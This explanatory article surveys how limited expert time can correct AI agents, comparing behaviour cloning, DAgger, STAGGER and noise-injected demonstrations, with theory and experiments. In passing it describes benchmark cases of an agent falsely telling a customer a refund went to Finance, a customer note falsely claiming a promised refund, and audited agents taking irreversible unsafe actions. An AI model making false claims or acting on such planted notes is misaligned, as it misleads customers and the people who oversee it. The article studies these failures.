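# Correcting AI agents with limited expert time: preparing data before deployment or answering questions during it

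## The two ways to spend an expert's time

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, choosing an action at each step, such as looking up an order, sending a message or paying out money. Many agents now run on a large language model. Some agents have to match the judgement of an expert, meaning someone who knows the work, though in some experiments a stronger model is used in place of a person. An expert's time is usually scarce, and developers can use it in two ways. They can have the expert prepare examples before the agent is released, or have the expert available afterwards to answer the agent's questions and correct its mistakes. This choice predates large language models, and robotics researchers were already working on a version of it in 2010.

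Suppose an online shop is building an agent to handle refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, because it requires judgement and involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The shop can spare 100 hours of its most experienced support worker's time. (The figures in this example are invented.) If she spends them before deployment, she works through tickets while software logs every step. A ten-step ticket takes her five minutes, so she completes 1,200 tickets, or 12,000 steps, each pairing a situation with what she did in it. The shop trains the agent on these and releases it.

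If the expert saves her hours for live work, the agent starts with only its general training, and she steps in when it asks for help or when someone notices a mistake. Each answer takes her longer than a step in a ticket she handles herself, because she first has to read a conversation she wasn't part of. At two minutes each, she can give 3,000 answers. If 60,000 tickets arrive in that period, she can help once on one ticket in twenty.

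The first plan takes a quarter as much of the expert's time per step, but her 12,000 steps leave out a kind of situation that the agent will often be in.

### Copying an expert, and drifting away from her

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, or state. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) define a language-model agent's state as the whole history of the task so far: the request, every action taken and every result that came back. A trajectory is one run from start to finish, written as a sequence of states and actions. Behaviour cloning means training a policy on recorded expert trajectories to predict the expert's actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this turns imitation into an ordinary prediction problem, so developers can use all the existing methods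 for such problems.

Ordinary prediction assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. An agent breaks that assumption because its actions affect which state comes next. Behaviour cloning picks the agent policy π with the lowest average error over the states that the expert's policy π* visits, but the error that matters after release is the average over the states that π visits. The difference between these two collections of states is called covariate shift.

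*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support-desk task in which a customer demands a refund far above what the agent may offer. Anything larger than a small goodwill credit needs approval from Finance, which the agent doesn't have. One wrong reply is to claim that the request has gone to Finance. Suppose the agent says this, and a day later the customer asks what Finance decided. The support worker never makes the false claim, so an agent trained on her 1,200 tickets has no example of how to take it back.

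Such states turn up often even when the error rate is small. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps, and the errors are independent, a 100-step run is free of error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. With accuracy p per step, the longest task an agent can finish without error at success rate s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 0.5, that is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 at 0.1%, so an expert who can remove the last few mistakes helps a lot on long tasks.

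As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, this is a sketch. It assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, notes that measured results fall both above and below the simple curve.

The errors are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, with each step labelled right or wrong in the software and computer-use tasks. In software engineering, steps were wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents working in a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of the increase may come from hard tasks, where every step is more likely to be wrong, so the figures alone don't prove that one error causes the next.

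Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They planted errors in a model's record of its own earlier answers on a simple running-sum task, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. Recent models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Covariate shift may therefore harm newer agents less than the older results suggest, at least on tasks as simple as addition.

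At the same overall error rate, clustering leaves more runs with no errors and puts more errors in the rest. Suppose that whether a step is wrong depends only on whether the previous step was, at the software rates above. In the long run, about 4.8% of steps are then wrong. A 28-step run, the average length in the software data, has no errors about 43% of the time, compared with 25% if errors occurred independently at the same rate.

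A run can also contain a mistake and still succeed. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents solved the task 72% of the time despite their mistakes, helped by failing tests and error messages, while the terminal agents did so 19% of the time. A refund desk probably offers little such feedback. If two customer accounts look alike and the agent pays the wrong one, the payment may well go through without an error message. Recoverability is how much a single wrong action worsens the outcome when the expert acts from then on, and much of the theory depends on it.

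### DAgger

Adding more expert demonstrations can fail to help at all. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human expert, on a track the kart could fall off. Extra laps by the expert did not improve the program's driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from the program's mistakes.

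Their alternative, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), has become the standard algorithm for interactive training, in which the expert gives the right action for states the agent itself has reached. It works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task a number of times, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy runs the task by itself and makes its mistakes. The developer records every state it passes through, including the bad ones that follow a mistake.
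3. The expert labels those states with the action she would have taken in each. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) phrases her job as a question, "Do I agree with the learner's action?", followed by what the learner should have done if she doesn't.
4. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a fresh policy on the whole collection.
5. The fresh policy runs the task, the expert labels again, and so on. At the end the developer keeps whichever policy did best on validation.

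On the kart track, each round used one lap, about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

The same authors also tried *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. Under the copied policy, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free when right beside one. DAgger's later rounds supplied those examples.

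Early rounds can waste the expert's effort, though. A poor first policy may leave Mario stuck in one place, generating hundreds of near-identical states to label. Ross and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the expert makes some of the moves during collection: half of them in round two, a quarter in round three, and so on. Average distance per stage rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long. The wasted labels matter little when the expert is a planner, but a support worker would spend part of the 100 hours producing them.

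### Three questions inside "before or during"

DAgger can be used before deployment, because none of the five steps above requires a real customer. The kart and Mario experiments took place entirely in games. Li and colleagues trained software agents on past programming problems with automatic tests, with a larger coding model as the expert. People often treat DAgger as a method for live use, partly because of how the literature describes this kind of training. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes interactive imitation as asking for expert help "during deployment", while *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) places the expert's answers "during training" and lists the need for a simulator as a drawback.

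A refund agent could go through the same process. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench, a test environment in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, follows a shop's written rules and processes refunds in a practice database. A shop could build a similar environment, let its half-trained agent make false promises to simulated customers, have the support worker label the mistakes, and retrain the agent before release.

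So "before or during" runs together three questions whose answers can vary separately.

The expert labels states she reached herself in behaviour cloning, and mostly states the agent reached in DAgger. Some methods mix the two. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) proposes letting the student model begin a task and having an expert model take over partway. The expert then has to continue from the student's mistakes, but every later state is partly the expert's doing. Another mixed method is perturbed data, where the developer deliberately introduces errors or noise while the expert works, and she shows how to recover. Those states are only a guess at where the agent will go wrong.

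Whether an agent has been released is a poor guide to what is at stake when an expert is asked to correct it. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes using DAgger to train a real drone to fly among trees. The half-trained policy controlled the drone while the pilot only supplied the commands he would have given, so the drone could crash even though it was still in training. A released refund agent, by contrast, puts little at stake when a person corrects a draft, if every draft waits for that person's approval. Plain DAgger on live tickets would be worse than either, because the expert's label does not replace the agent's action. The agent would issue the wrong refund, and the expert would only record afterwards what it should have done.

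*Does the agent learn from the answer?* Escalation means passing a decision to an expert during live work, and the expert's answer may settle only that case. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The worker supervising the agent's customer-service chats takes over and finishes a chat when monitoring software flags it as likely to fail, or when the worker decides to step in. This works whether or not anybody later trains the agent on the transcript. If nobody does, later customers with the same problem each take as much of the worker's time as the first.

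| Method | Whose states | Real consequences when the expert acts | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's | Only those of her own work | Training |
| Perturbed data | The expert's, pushed off course on purpose | None in a simulator, some on real equipment or tickets | Training |
| Interactive training in a simulator | Mostly the agent's | None | Training |
| Interactive training on real equipment or live work | Mostly the agent's | Yes | Training |
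| Escalation | The agent's | Yes, though a pause for approval can limit them | Settles the case, with or without later training |

### Cost, coverage and safety

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that each way of bringing an expert into training involves a tradeoff between coverage, safety and expert effort. Those three are sensible criteria for the whole comparison.

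Let C be the resources needed for one expert answer on an agent's state, divided by those needed for one offline example. The resources are the expert's time and whatever it takes to show her the agent's state. In the refund example, C is 4. It could be below 1 if she mostly approves actions that are already right, and far higher than 4 if she has to sit idle between questions.

Coverage is the share of situations the agent meets for which it has had relevant instruction. Some of these situations come from the agent's own mistakes, and interactive training finds them even in a simulator. Others come from outside the agent, such as from customers. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the agent has to summarise a ticket in which the customer has left a note falsely claiming that staff had promised a full refund. The support worker can write an example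 of that trick in advance if she thinks of it, and a simulated customer will try it only if somebody programmed it to. Live customers try such tricks without anyone having to anticipate them, which is the best argument for saving some expert hours until after release.

Safety here means limiting the harm an agent does while it is still learning or waiting for help. OpenAI advises that humans oversee large refunds, cancelled orders and other hard-to-reverse actions until they have confidence in the agent. But an agent that relies on asking has to notice when it needs help, and Rahman and colleagues found that in 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one. In a separate audit, they found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that counted as successes.

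The evidence is uneven. Proofs count labels or trajectories but not the minutes each one takes. Simulations, and most training experiments on language models, use a program as the expert, so they are informative about coverage but tell us almost nothing about human effort. Li and colleagues, for example, asked their expert model for a label at every state, and few employers would pay a person to do that. Robot experiments do use human experts, but mostly on narrow tasks. Other studies test whether language models ask for help at sensible moments. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the escalation thresholds of two models from the same family, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, differed by 38 percentage points. Records of deployed systems are the closest to the refund desk, but they seldom include a control group. The Taobao study is an exception, with 647 randomly assigned workers and 680,676 chats,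 but it dates from August 2024, and the agent was allowed to handle less than a tenth of the chats.

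## Proofs about how many expert labels each strategy needs

A shop that has to divide up its support worker's 100 hours would like a formula that predicts performance from hours. Researchers have been proving formulas of roughly this kind since 2010. Their proofs all compare behaviour cloning with interactive training, whether before or after release. Asking the expert about the agent's own states first looked clearly better, then no better in general, then better again after two researchers changed the unit for counting the expert's work.

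### Errors that grow with the square of the task length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the result that gave behaviour cloning its poor reputation. Suppose a task has H steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the cloned agent disagrees with the expert on a share ε of steps, measured over the states the expert visits. Then the agent's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε.

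The bound grows with the square of the task's length because, in the worst case, every step after the first wrong one is also wrong. With ε = 0.1%, a 100-step task then contains about 4.9 wrong steps on average and a 200-step task about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra errors do grow with the square of the length.

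Their theorem for interactive training replaces one factor of H with μ, the most loss that a single mistake can cause. The proof compares a run in which the agent acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task with a run in which the expert takes over one step later. The two runs differ in only one decision, which causes a loss of at most μ if the agent disagrees with the expert and no loss otherwise. Moving the handover one step at a time from the start of the task to the end turns the expert's run into the agent's run in H comparisons. If the agent disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in its own runs, the total loss is at most μHε.

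The number μ is the task's recoverability, and Foster and colleagues define it precisely. Let Q(x, a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state x and leaving every later step to the expert. Then

μ = max [ Q(x, the expert's action) − Q(x, a) ],

where the maximum runs over every state, every action and every step of the task, and actions better than the expert's count as zero. If the total reward for a task lies between 0 and R, so does μ.

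Because μ is a maximum, one terrible action in one state is enough to make it large. Suppose the shop scores each ticket from 0 to 100. A curt reply that the support worker then smooths over might lower the score by 2 points. Sending the wrong customer money that can't be recovered might lower it by 100, and μ is then 100 even if every other possible mistake is as minor as the curt reply. Ross and colleagues are slightly more lenient, since they only count states that the trained agent reaches.

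With H = 100 and ε = 1%, the bound for cloning is 100, the same as getting every step wrong, so it guarantees nothing. The bound for DAgger with μ = 5 is 5 plus a constant. This comparison overstates DAgger's advantage because ε measures a different error in each bound. For cloning, it is the error on the expert's own states, which tend to be similar, while for DAgger it is the error on all the states that successive versions of the agent reached. A small model may fit those more varied states less well. DAgger's number of training rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to μH, and its advantage disappears if μ is as large as H.

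### Behaviour cloning without the square

The bound H²ε takes the error rate ε as given and doesn't show how fast it falls as the expert gives more examples. In 2024, Foster and colleagues derived the loss directly from the number of demonstrations, and their result has no H² factor.

Their agent learns by minimising the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. A policy gives each possible action a probability, and training selects the policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest joint probability. With B candidate policies and N expert trajectories, the cloned agent falls short of the expert by at most 8R·log(2B/δ)/N, or roughly R·log B/N, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound depends on task length only through R, which may be larger for longer tasks.

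A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose every candidate always picks the same action in the same state, and we discard any candidate that contradicts a recording. A candidate that departs from the expert at least once on a fraction p of tasks survives N recordings with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With B candidates, it is unlikely that any survivor has p much above (log B)/N. When a survivor then works alone, it is in exactly the states the expert would have been in until its first departure, so it still departs on only a fraction p of tasks. It loses at most R on each of those, so its average loss per task is at most pR, regardless of how many steps the task has or how badly things go after the departure.

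With a million candidates, 1,200 recorded tickets and δ = 1%, p is at most about 1.5%. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so the formula is better for seeing how the loss scales than for predicting its size.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the expert always acts the same way in the same state. If the expert's choices vary, the loss can shrink with 1/√N instead of 1/N, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories, and interaction doesn't fix this in general. One of the B candidates also has to be exactly the expert's policy, a condition theorists call realizability.

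Finally, the agent has to use one policy throughout the task, as a language model does. If it has a separate policy for each step, every combination of those policies counts as a candidate, so log B grows in proportion to H. If rewards also add up over the steps, so that R = H, the bound again grows with the square of H. DAgger has a real advantage in that setting, because its bound has μ in place of R.

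Foster and colleagues then proved that when the policy is shared across steps, interaction cannot beat cloning in general. They constructed a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, on which every method loses at least a constant times H/N after N trajectories, even if it queries the expert at every step. The agent can never leave the state it starts in. If one of the two starting states comes up only about once in N tasks, an agent that hasn't seen it has to guess what to do there, and it repeats a wrong guess for all H steps. Asking the expert doesn't help, because the agent can't make the rare starting state come up sooner. A refund desk has the same difficulty with a kind of complaint that arrives once a year.

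They also tested the prediction about length, using neural networks as experts. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloning did no worse on longer runs once they had put total reward on a common scale. It did do worse on longer strings in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the expert network itself had to be more complex as the strings grew. Long office tasks may resemble the brackets more than the walking, because an agent at the end of a long ticket has to keep track of everything it promised earlier, while a robot's hundredth step is much like its tenth.

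Some of their examples do favour asking. In one, a two-step task, the expert's first move is very hard to predict and the second is easy. A cloned agent has to learn the hard move, while an interactive one can get it wrong and learn the easy correction. In another, a state the expert never visits would reveal which of two candidate policies the expert is using. An agent that deliberately goes there learns the expert's policy in a few episodes, but DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't seek out informative states. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived, but they show that asking can help greatly on particular tasks even if it is no better in general.

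### Paying for one answer at a time

Trajectories are an odd unit for measuring an expert's work, because the usual form of DAgger requests a label for every state in a run, and many of those labels may be redundant. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states instead. This makes a great difference in the two-state task, where the agent never leaves its starting state. The demonstrator gives the same answer H times, so, as Li and Zhang observe, one label is as informative as a whole labelled trajectory.

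Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that requests one label per run:

1. Every candidate policy starts with the same weight. At each step of a run, the agent draws a candidate according to the weights and takes the action that candidate picks.
2. When the run is over, the developer chooses one of its states at random.
3. The expert gives the right action for that state and nothing else.
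4. The developer multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate had given to the expert's action. Candidates that considered it unlikely lose influence, and the next run uses the new weights.
5. After N answers there are N versions of the agent. The finished agent picks one of them at random before each task and sticks with it, which avoids spending further expert labels on finding the best version.

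If the expert is deterministic and its policy is among the candidates, the finished agent falls short of the expert by at most μH·(log B + 2·log(1/δ))/N, or roughly μH·log B/N. The rough form follows because the error rate on the agent's own states falls like log B/N, a task has H steps, and each error adds at most μ to the shortfall.

To compare this with cloning, give both methods the same budget. Let an offline example cost 1 unit and an answer cost C units. The price of N answers is CN, which would instead buy CN/H complete demonstrations. Cloning with that many demonstrations has a bound of RH·log B/(CN). Asking therefore has the better bound when

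μH·log B/N < RH·log B/(CN).

H, log B and N all cancel, leaving C < R/μ. With R = 100 and μ = 5, the strategies break even when an answer takes 20 times as much expert time as an offline example. If we also assume that H = 100, log B = 14 (about 1.2 million candidates) and the budget is 280,000 units, and ignore the terms in δ, cloning gets 2,800 demonstrations.

| Price of an answer, C | Answers within the budget | Bound on loss from asking | Bound on loss from cloning |
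|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 14,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 7,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The condition holds when the worst single mistake loses less than 1/C of a whole task's value. At the refund desk, where C is 4, that is a quarter of a ticket's value. If even one payment can't be recovered, μ equals R and the break-even point becomes C = 1. Li and Zhang assume that C is at least 1, so their theorem gives no reason to ask the expert at such a desk.

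The break-even point is approximate because both formulas are upper bounds on the loss, with different constants, and either method may do much better than its bound. This is why Li and Zhang require C to be well below R/μ. On the two-state task, however, the number of labelled steps actually needed to reach a given loss grows with H² for cloning and with H for STAGGER. Using a single value of C is also a simplification. Li and Zhang mention that each label may take less effort when an expert takes over for a short stretch than when the expert answers isolated questions.

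### The cliff

A developer can also combine the two methods. In Li and Zhang's hybrid, WARM-STAGGER, the developer first collects demonstrations and discards every candidate policy that contradicts them, then runs STAGGER on the rest. They prove that its loss is at most about the smaller of two amounts, one that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows and one that shrinks as the number of answers grows. The first can be up to H times the bound for plain cloning, because the proof has to cover policies that mix different candidates at different steps. Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove this factor of H. The second is STAGGER's own bound, with B reduced to the number of remaining candidates.

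A guarantee of doing not much worse than either method is a modest reason for combining them. Li and Zhang have a better one, a task in which a vehicle drives along a cliff. It contains four kinds of place:

- On the edge, the right action usually keeps the vehicle on the edge and occasionally takes it onto a slope. Any wrong action sends it over.
- At the bottom of the cliff, no action helps.
- On the slope, the right action leads back to the edge and a wrong one leads to a rest area. The slope has many positions, each with its own right action.
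- In the rest area, an agent that doesn't know the right action stays put until the task ends.

The expert makes no mistakes on the slope and never enters the rest area, so demonstrations contain no examples of how to leave it. A cloned agent can succeed only by never entering the rest area. This requires demonstrations of nearly every position on the slope, but the expert is rarely there.

STAGGER has the opposite problem. An agent that starts with no training soon drives off the edge. A state picked at random from that run is usually at the bottom of the cliff, where the expert's answer is useless, so the agent learns about the edge very slowly.

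WARM-STAGGER avoids both problems. The expert spends most of its time on the edge, so a moderate number of demonstrations is enough to cover the edge. The agent can then drive safely until it drifts onto the slope, makes a mistake and ends up in the rest area, where it gets an answer. After that, its mistakes on the slope do little harm.

The counts here ignore constants, and S is the total number of states. Cloning still loses a large share of the reward after S demonstrations of H steps each, or HS labelled steps, and so does STAGGER after HS answers. WARM-STAGGER matches the expert with about S/H demonstrations, or S labelled steps, plus a small, fixed number of answers.

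The refund desk has both kinds of trap. An irrecoverable payment is like the bottom of the cliff. A false claim that Finance has the request is like the rest area, because the support worker's tickets don't show how to recover from it. The example suggests that she should spend most of her hours on recorded tickets and a few answering the agent's questions when it gets into trouble. A developer who relied on the break-even formula would have missed this. A fall ruins the whole task, so μ is close to R, and the formula gives no reason to ask questions. Yet a few questions help a lot once demonstrations have taught the agent to avoid the edge.

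Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps per task, with reward only on the edge and C = 1. Cloning improved slowly, even with demonstrations covering 80% of the slope, and STAGGER was slow as well. The hybrid's results depended on how many demonstrated steps it started with. With 200, the length of two runs, it still had to explore the edge before it could reach the slope safely. With 800 it clearly beat both pure methods, and with 3,200 it improved as soon as it began to explore the rest area. The simulation confirms their reasoning, but they designed the task to favor mixing the two methods, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are.

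### Tests on simulated robots

A fairer trial used neural networks as the experts on four standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to walk or run. At C = 1, STAGGER did better than cloning, and with half as many labels it still matched or beat cloning on several tasks. The gain was smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper.

To test the hybrid, Li and Zhang set a budget of 400 units for Ant and Hopper and 1,200 for HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and spent an eighth, a quarter or a half of it on demonstrations. At C = 1, the hybrid did about as well as STAGGER overall and better on Ant. At C = 2, it did best across the four tasks if the share spent on demonstrations was suitable, but a developer would have to guess that share in advance.

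The set-up favored asking in one respect. A full run lasts 1,000 steps, and the cloning data consisted of consecutive steps, so 400 units covered less than half of one run. At C = 1, STAGGER's 400 answers came from 400 separate runs, which probably gave it more varied states. The theorems also assume a finite list of actions, but these bodies move by continuous amounts. With continuous actions, imitation errors can sometimes grow exponentially with task length.

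### Agents that cannot copy the expert exactly

Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A support worker may remember a phone call that the agent has no record of, and a small model may not be able to reproduce what a large one does.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much the results depend on whether the student can represent the expert. They improved a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and used the improved version as the expert for the original. The student could certainly represent this expert, since both came from the same model. On number puzzles and mathematics problems, plain cloning matched the expert. On-policy distillation, in which the expert model assesses the student's own answers, was neither more accurate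 nor faster to train. This agrees with Foster and colleagues. When the student instead cloned a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, on school mathematics, it fell well short of its teacher.

Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning can fail in this way even when the whole task is a single step. A strong expert may rarely give answers that a limited student could learn, so recordings contain very few of them. An expert that responds to the student's own attempts can identify the good ones. In their proof, however, the expert reports the exact probability it would have given to the student's answer, which a language model can do but a person can't.

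*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, including Foster, 2026) considers a different burden on the student, the capacity it needs to imitate the expert. Much of what an expert does is arbitrary. The support worker might always look up the order before the customer's account, even though either sequence would work, and a cloned agent has to use some of its capacity to learn that habit. An agent could manage with less capacity if it learned only Q, the value of each action when the expert handles the rest.

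Viano and colleagues give an interactive algorithm, OVI, that learns this way, and they prove that no offline method can do so efficiently in general. Even with two-step tasks and only two candidates for Q, the number of demonstrations an offline learner needs can grow in proportion to the number of states. In experiments on four simple control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units per layer and the students had between 2 and 64. With 64 units, cloning and DAgger both did well. As the student shrank, both got worse, but OVI still did well. So to do well, small students had to use the expert's answers differently from DAgger, as well as ask questions. The number of questions in OVI's guarantee grows with at least the fifth power of H, so the guarantee is poor for long tasks.

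### Runs, delays and accidents

Li and Zhang count only the expert's labels, not the agent runs needed to collect them. STAGGER takes one label per run, so the support worker's 3,000 answers would require 3,000 complete runs by unfinished versions of the agent. In a simulator these runs would take computing time, but on live tickets each one would involve a customer.

The bounds limit only the finished agent's loss, not the mistakes it makes during training. An agent that falls off the cliff a thousand times while learning to stay on the edge can have the same guarantee as one that never falls. When mistakes can't be undone, developers need a theorem that also limits the mistakes made during training.

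STAGGER also updates the agent after every answer. If the expert replies the next morning, the agent either waits or keeps running without the update. Li and Zhang note that labelling whole trajectories causes a similar delay, which can multiply the number of labels needed by H.

All of these proofs also assume that the tasks in training and after release come from the same source. If a new kind of refund fraud appears after release, none of the guarantees covers it, no matter how the shop used its expert's time.

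### Experts who slip

Adam Block, who co-wrote Foster's 2024 paper, also co-wrote a reply to it, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The reply keeps the realizability assumption but allows the expert to make mistakes. At each step, the expert acts correctly with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action from some noise distribution. The agent has to match what the expert would achieve without the noise.

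In the worst case, the slips multiply the number of demonstrations that cloning needs by about (1 − η)^−(H+2). For a 100-step task, this is a factor of 2.8 if the expert slips on 1% of steps, 187 at 5%, and more than 46,000 at 10%. A slip during a demonstration can change everything after it, and few long demonstrations are free of slips. When the agent controls the run and the expert only labels it, a slip makes one label wrong but doesn't change the run. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of runs interactive training needs then grows at most with the square of H.

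They also trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, showing their working. The expert was another model that had a 20% chance of making an error on each token (a piece of text, here part of the sum) and wrote random tokens after its first error. Models trained with NAIL, their interactive method in which the student always writes its most probable token while collecting labels, reached perfect accuracy. Models trained by cloning or by two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million expert interactions. When the expert made no errors, models trained by cloning learned fastest.

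Human errors are often harder to handle than this. A support worker who has misunderstood a rule gives the same wrong answer every time, and without further assumptions no method can separate such errors from her real judgement. But people also notice and correct many of their slips. If the support worker opens the wrong account while recording a ticket, sees the wrong name and goes back, the recording contains an example of recovery that a perfect demonstration would lack.

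## Perturbed demonstrations as a substitute for questions

When a support worker opens the wrong account and goes back, she records an example of recovery by accident. Noise injection produces such examples deliberately. While the expert demonstrates a task, software adds a small random error to each command before carrying it out, and she corrects for the result. The recording pairs each state with the command she gave, not the altered one, so an agent trained to imitate the recording has examples of getting back on course. The agent never has control while the expert is working, and she doesn't have to answer any questions.

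*DART*, a blog post by Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) about their own version of the method, describes ALVINN, a self-driving car from the late 1980s. ALVINN copied a human driver who had always kept to the middle of the road, so it couldn't recover when it drifted towards the edge. Noise added to the steering during the demonstrations would have pushed the human off centre too, and the recordings would have included the corrections.

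### Fitting the noise to the agent's errors

Noise is most useful when it resembles the mistakes the finished agent will make. If the noise is too weak, the expert has little to recover from, and if it is too strong, she spends her time on situations the agent would never get into. But the finished agent doesn't exist until she has given the demonstrations. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), which Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper that is also called *DART*, deals with this in rounds:

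1. The expert gives some demonstrations, with a first guess at the noise or with none, and the developer trains a policy on them.
2. On demonstrations held back from training, the developer compares the policy's command with the expert's in every state. This takes none of the expert's time, because her commands are already in the recording.
3. The developer gives the noise the same typical size and direction as those differences. If the noise is Gaussian, its covariance is the average of (π(x) − π*(x))(π(x) − π*(x))ᵀ, where π is the policy and π* the expert. A policy that errs mostly from left to right gets noise that pushes mostly from left to right.
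4. If the finished policy will probably make larger errors in its own runs than on the expert's states, the developer scales the noise up.
5. The expert gives more demonstrations under the new noise, the developer retrains on all the data, and the process returns to step 2.

Laskey and colleagues support this choice with a bound. If the loss per step is at most 1, the policy's total loss in its own runs differs from its total loss on the noisy demonstrations by at most H√(D/2), where H is again the number of steps and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two collections of trajectories differ. Step 3 is meant to make D small. They also prove that D is always smaller with Gaussian noise than without any, but this result is weaker than it may appear, because without noise D is infinite as soon as the policy departs from the expert at all. With noise D is finite, but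 the bound is informative only if D is below 2, because the total loss can't exceed H anyway.

### DART on simulated and real robots

The case for DART therefore depended on experiments. Laskey and colleagues first compared it with DAgger on four simulated robots (Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid), with a neural network as the expert. DART did as well as DAgger on all four, while plain cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, the most complex of the four, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained its policy after every demonstration. DAgger did much worse there when it was retrained less often.

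The difference in safety was larger. During data collection on Humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by 5%. DAgger's half-trained policies earned over 80% less than the expert, and a real robot running them would probably have fallen often.

Fitting the noise also mattered. Noise of an arbitrary size, equally strong in every direction, did badly. In a follow-up, Laskey and colleagues drew the directions at random and varied the size. At the right size, random directions could do as well as DART, but at other sizes the losses were sometimes much higher. DART may therefore help mainly by finding a suitable size for the noise rather than by fitting its directions.

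Laskey and colleagues then had four people teach a Toyota robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard by pushing other objects aside. Each policy trained on 10 clean demonstrations and 30 more that were either all clean or all had the same level of noise. The robot succeeded 49% of the time when those 30 were clean and 79% when they contained noise with three times the measured squared error. With six times the squared error, it succeeded 72% of the time, and the researchers suggest this may have been too much noise for the human supervisors.

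The same kind of robot also learned to make a bed from 50 demonstrations. One policy chose where to grip the sheet, and another decided whether to try again or move to the other side of the bed. With unfamiliar objects lying on the bed, the robot covered 97% of it after training with noise and 63% after plain cloning. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg explain that demonstrations without noise contained hardly any failed grips, so the second policy had not learned to recognise a failure. The noise shifted the grip slightly, which added failed grips to the training data.

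Neither experiment with human supervisors included DAgger, so in 2017 the evidence that noise could replace questions came from simulations. The expert in those simulations was a program, which noise couldn't tire or confuse.

### How small errors can grow exponentially

Foster and colleagues' proof that cloning need not perform worse on long tasks applies to agents that can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. An agent that picks among a few buttons can do this, but a robot arm can't. If the expert moves the arm 21.3 millimetres, the policy's command will almost always be slightly different.

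Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their result concerns stability, meaning whether the effect of a nudge wears off. If a tenth of any deviation disappears at each step, for example, only 12% remains after 20 steps. A hanging pendulum is stable by itself, while a broom balanced on someone's palm is stable only as long as the person keeps adjusting.

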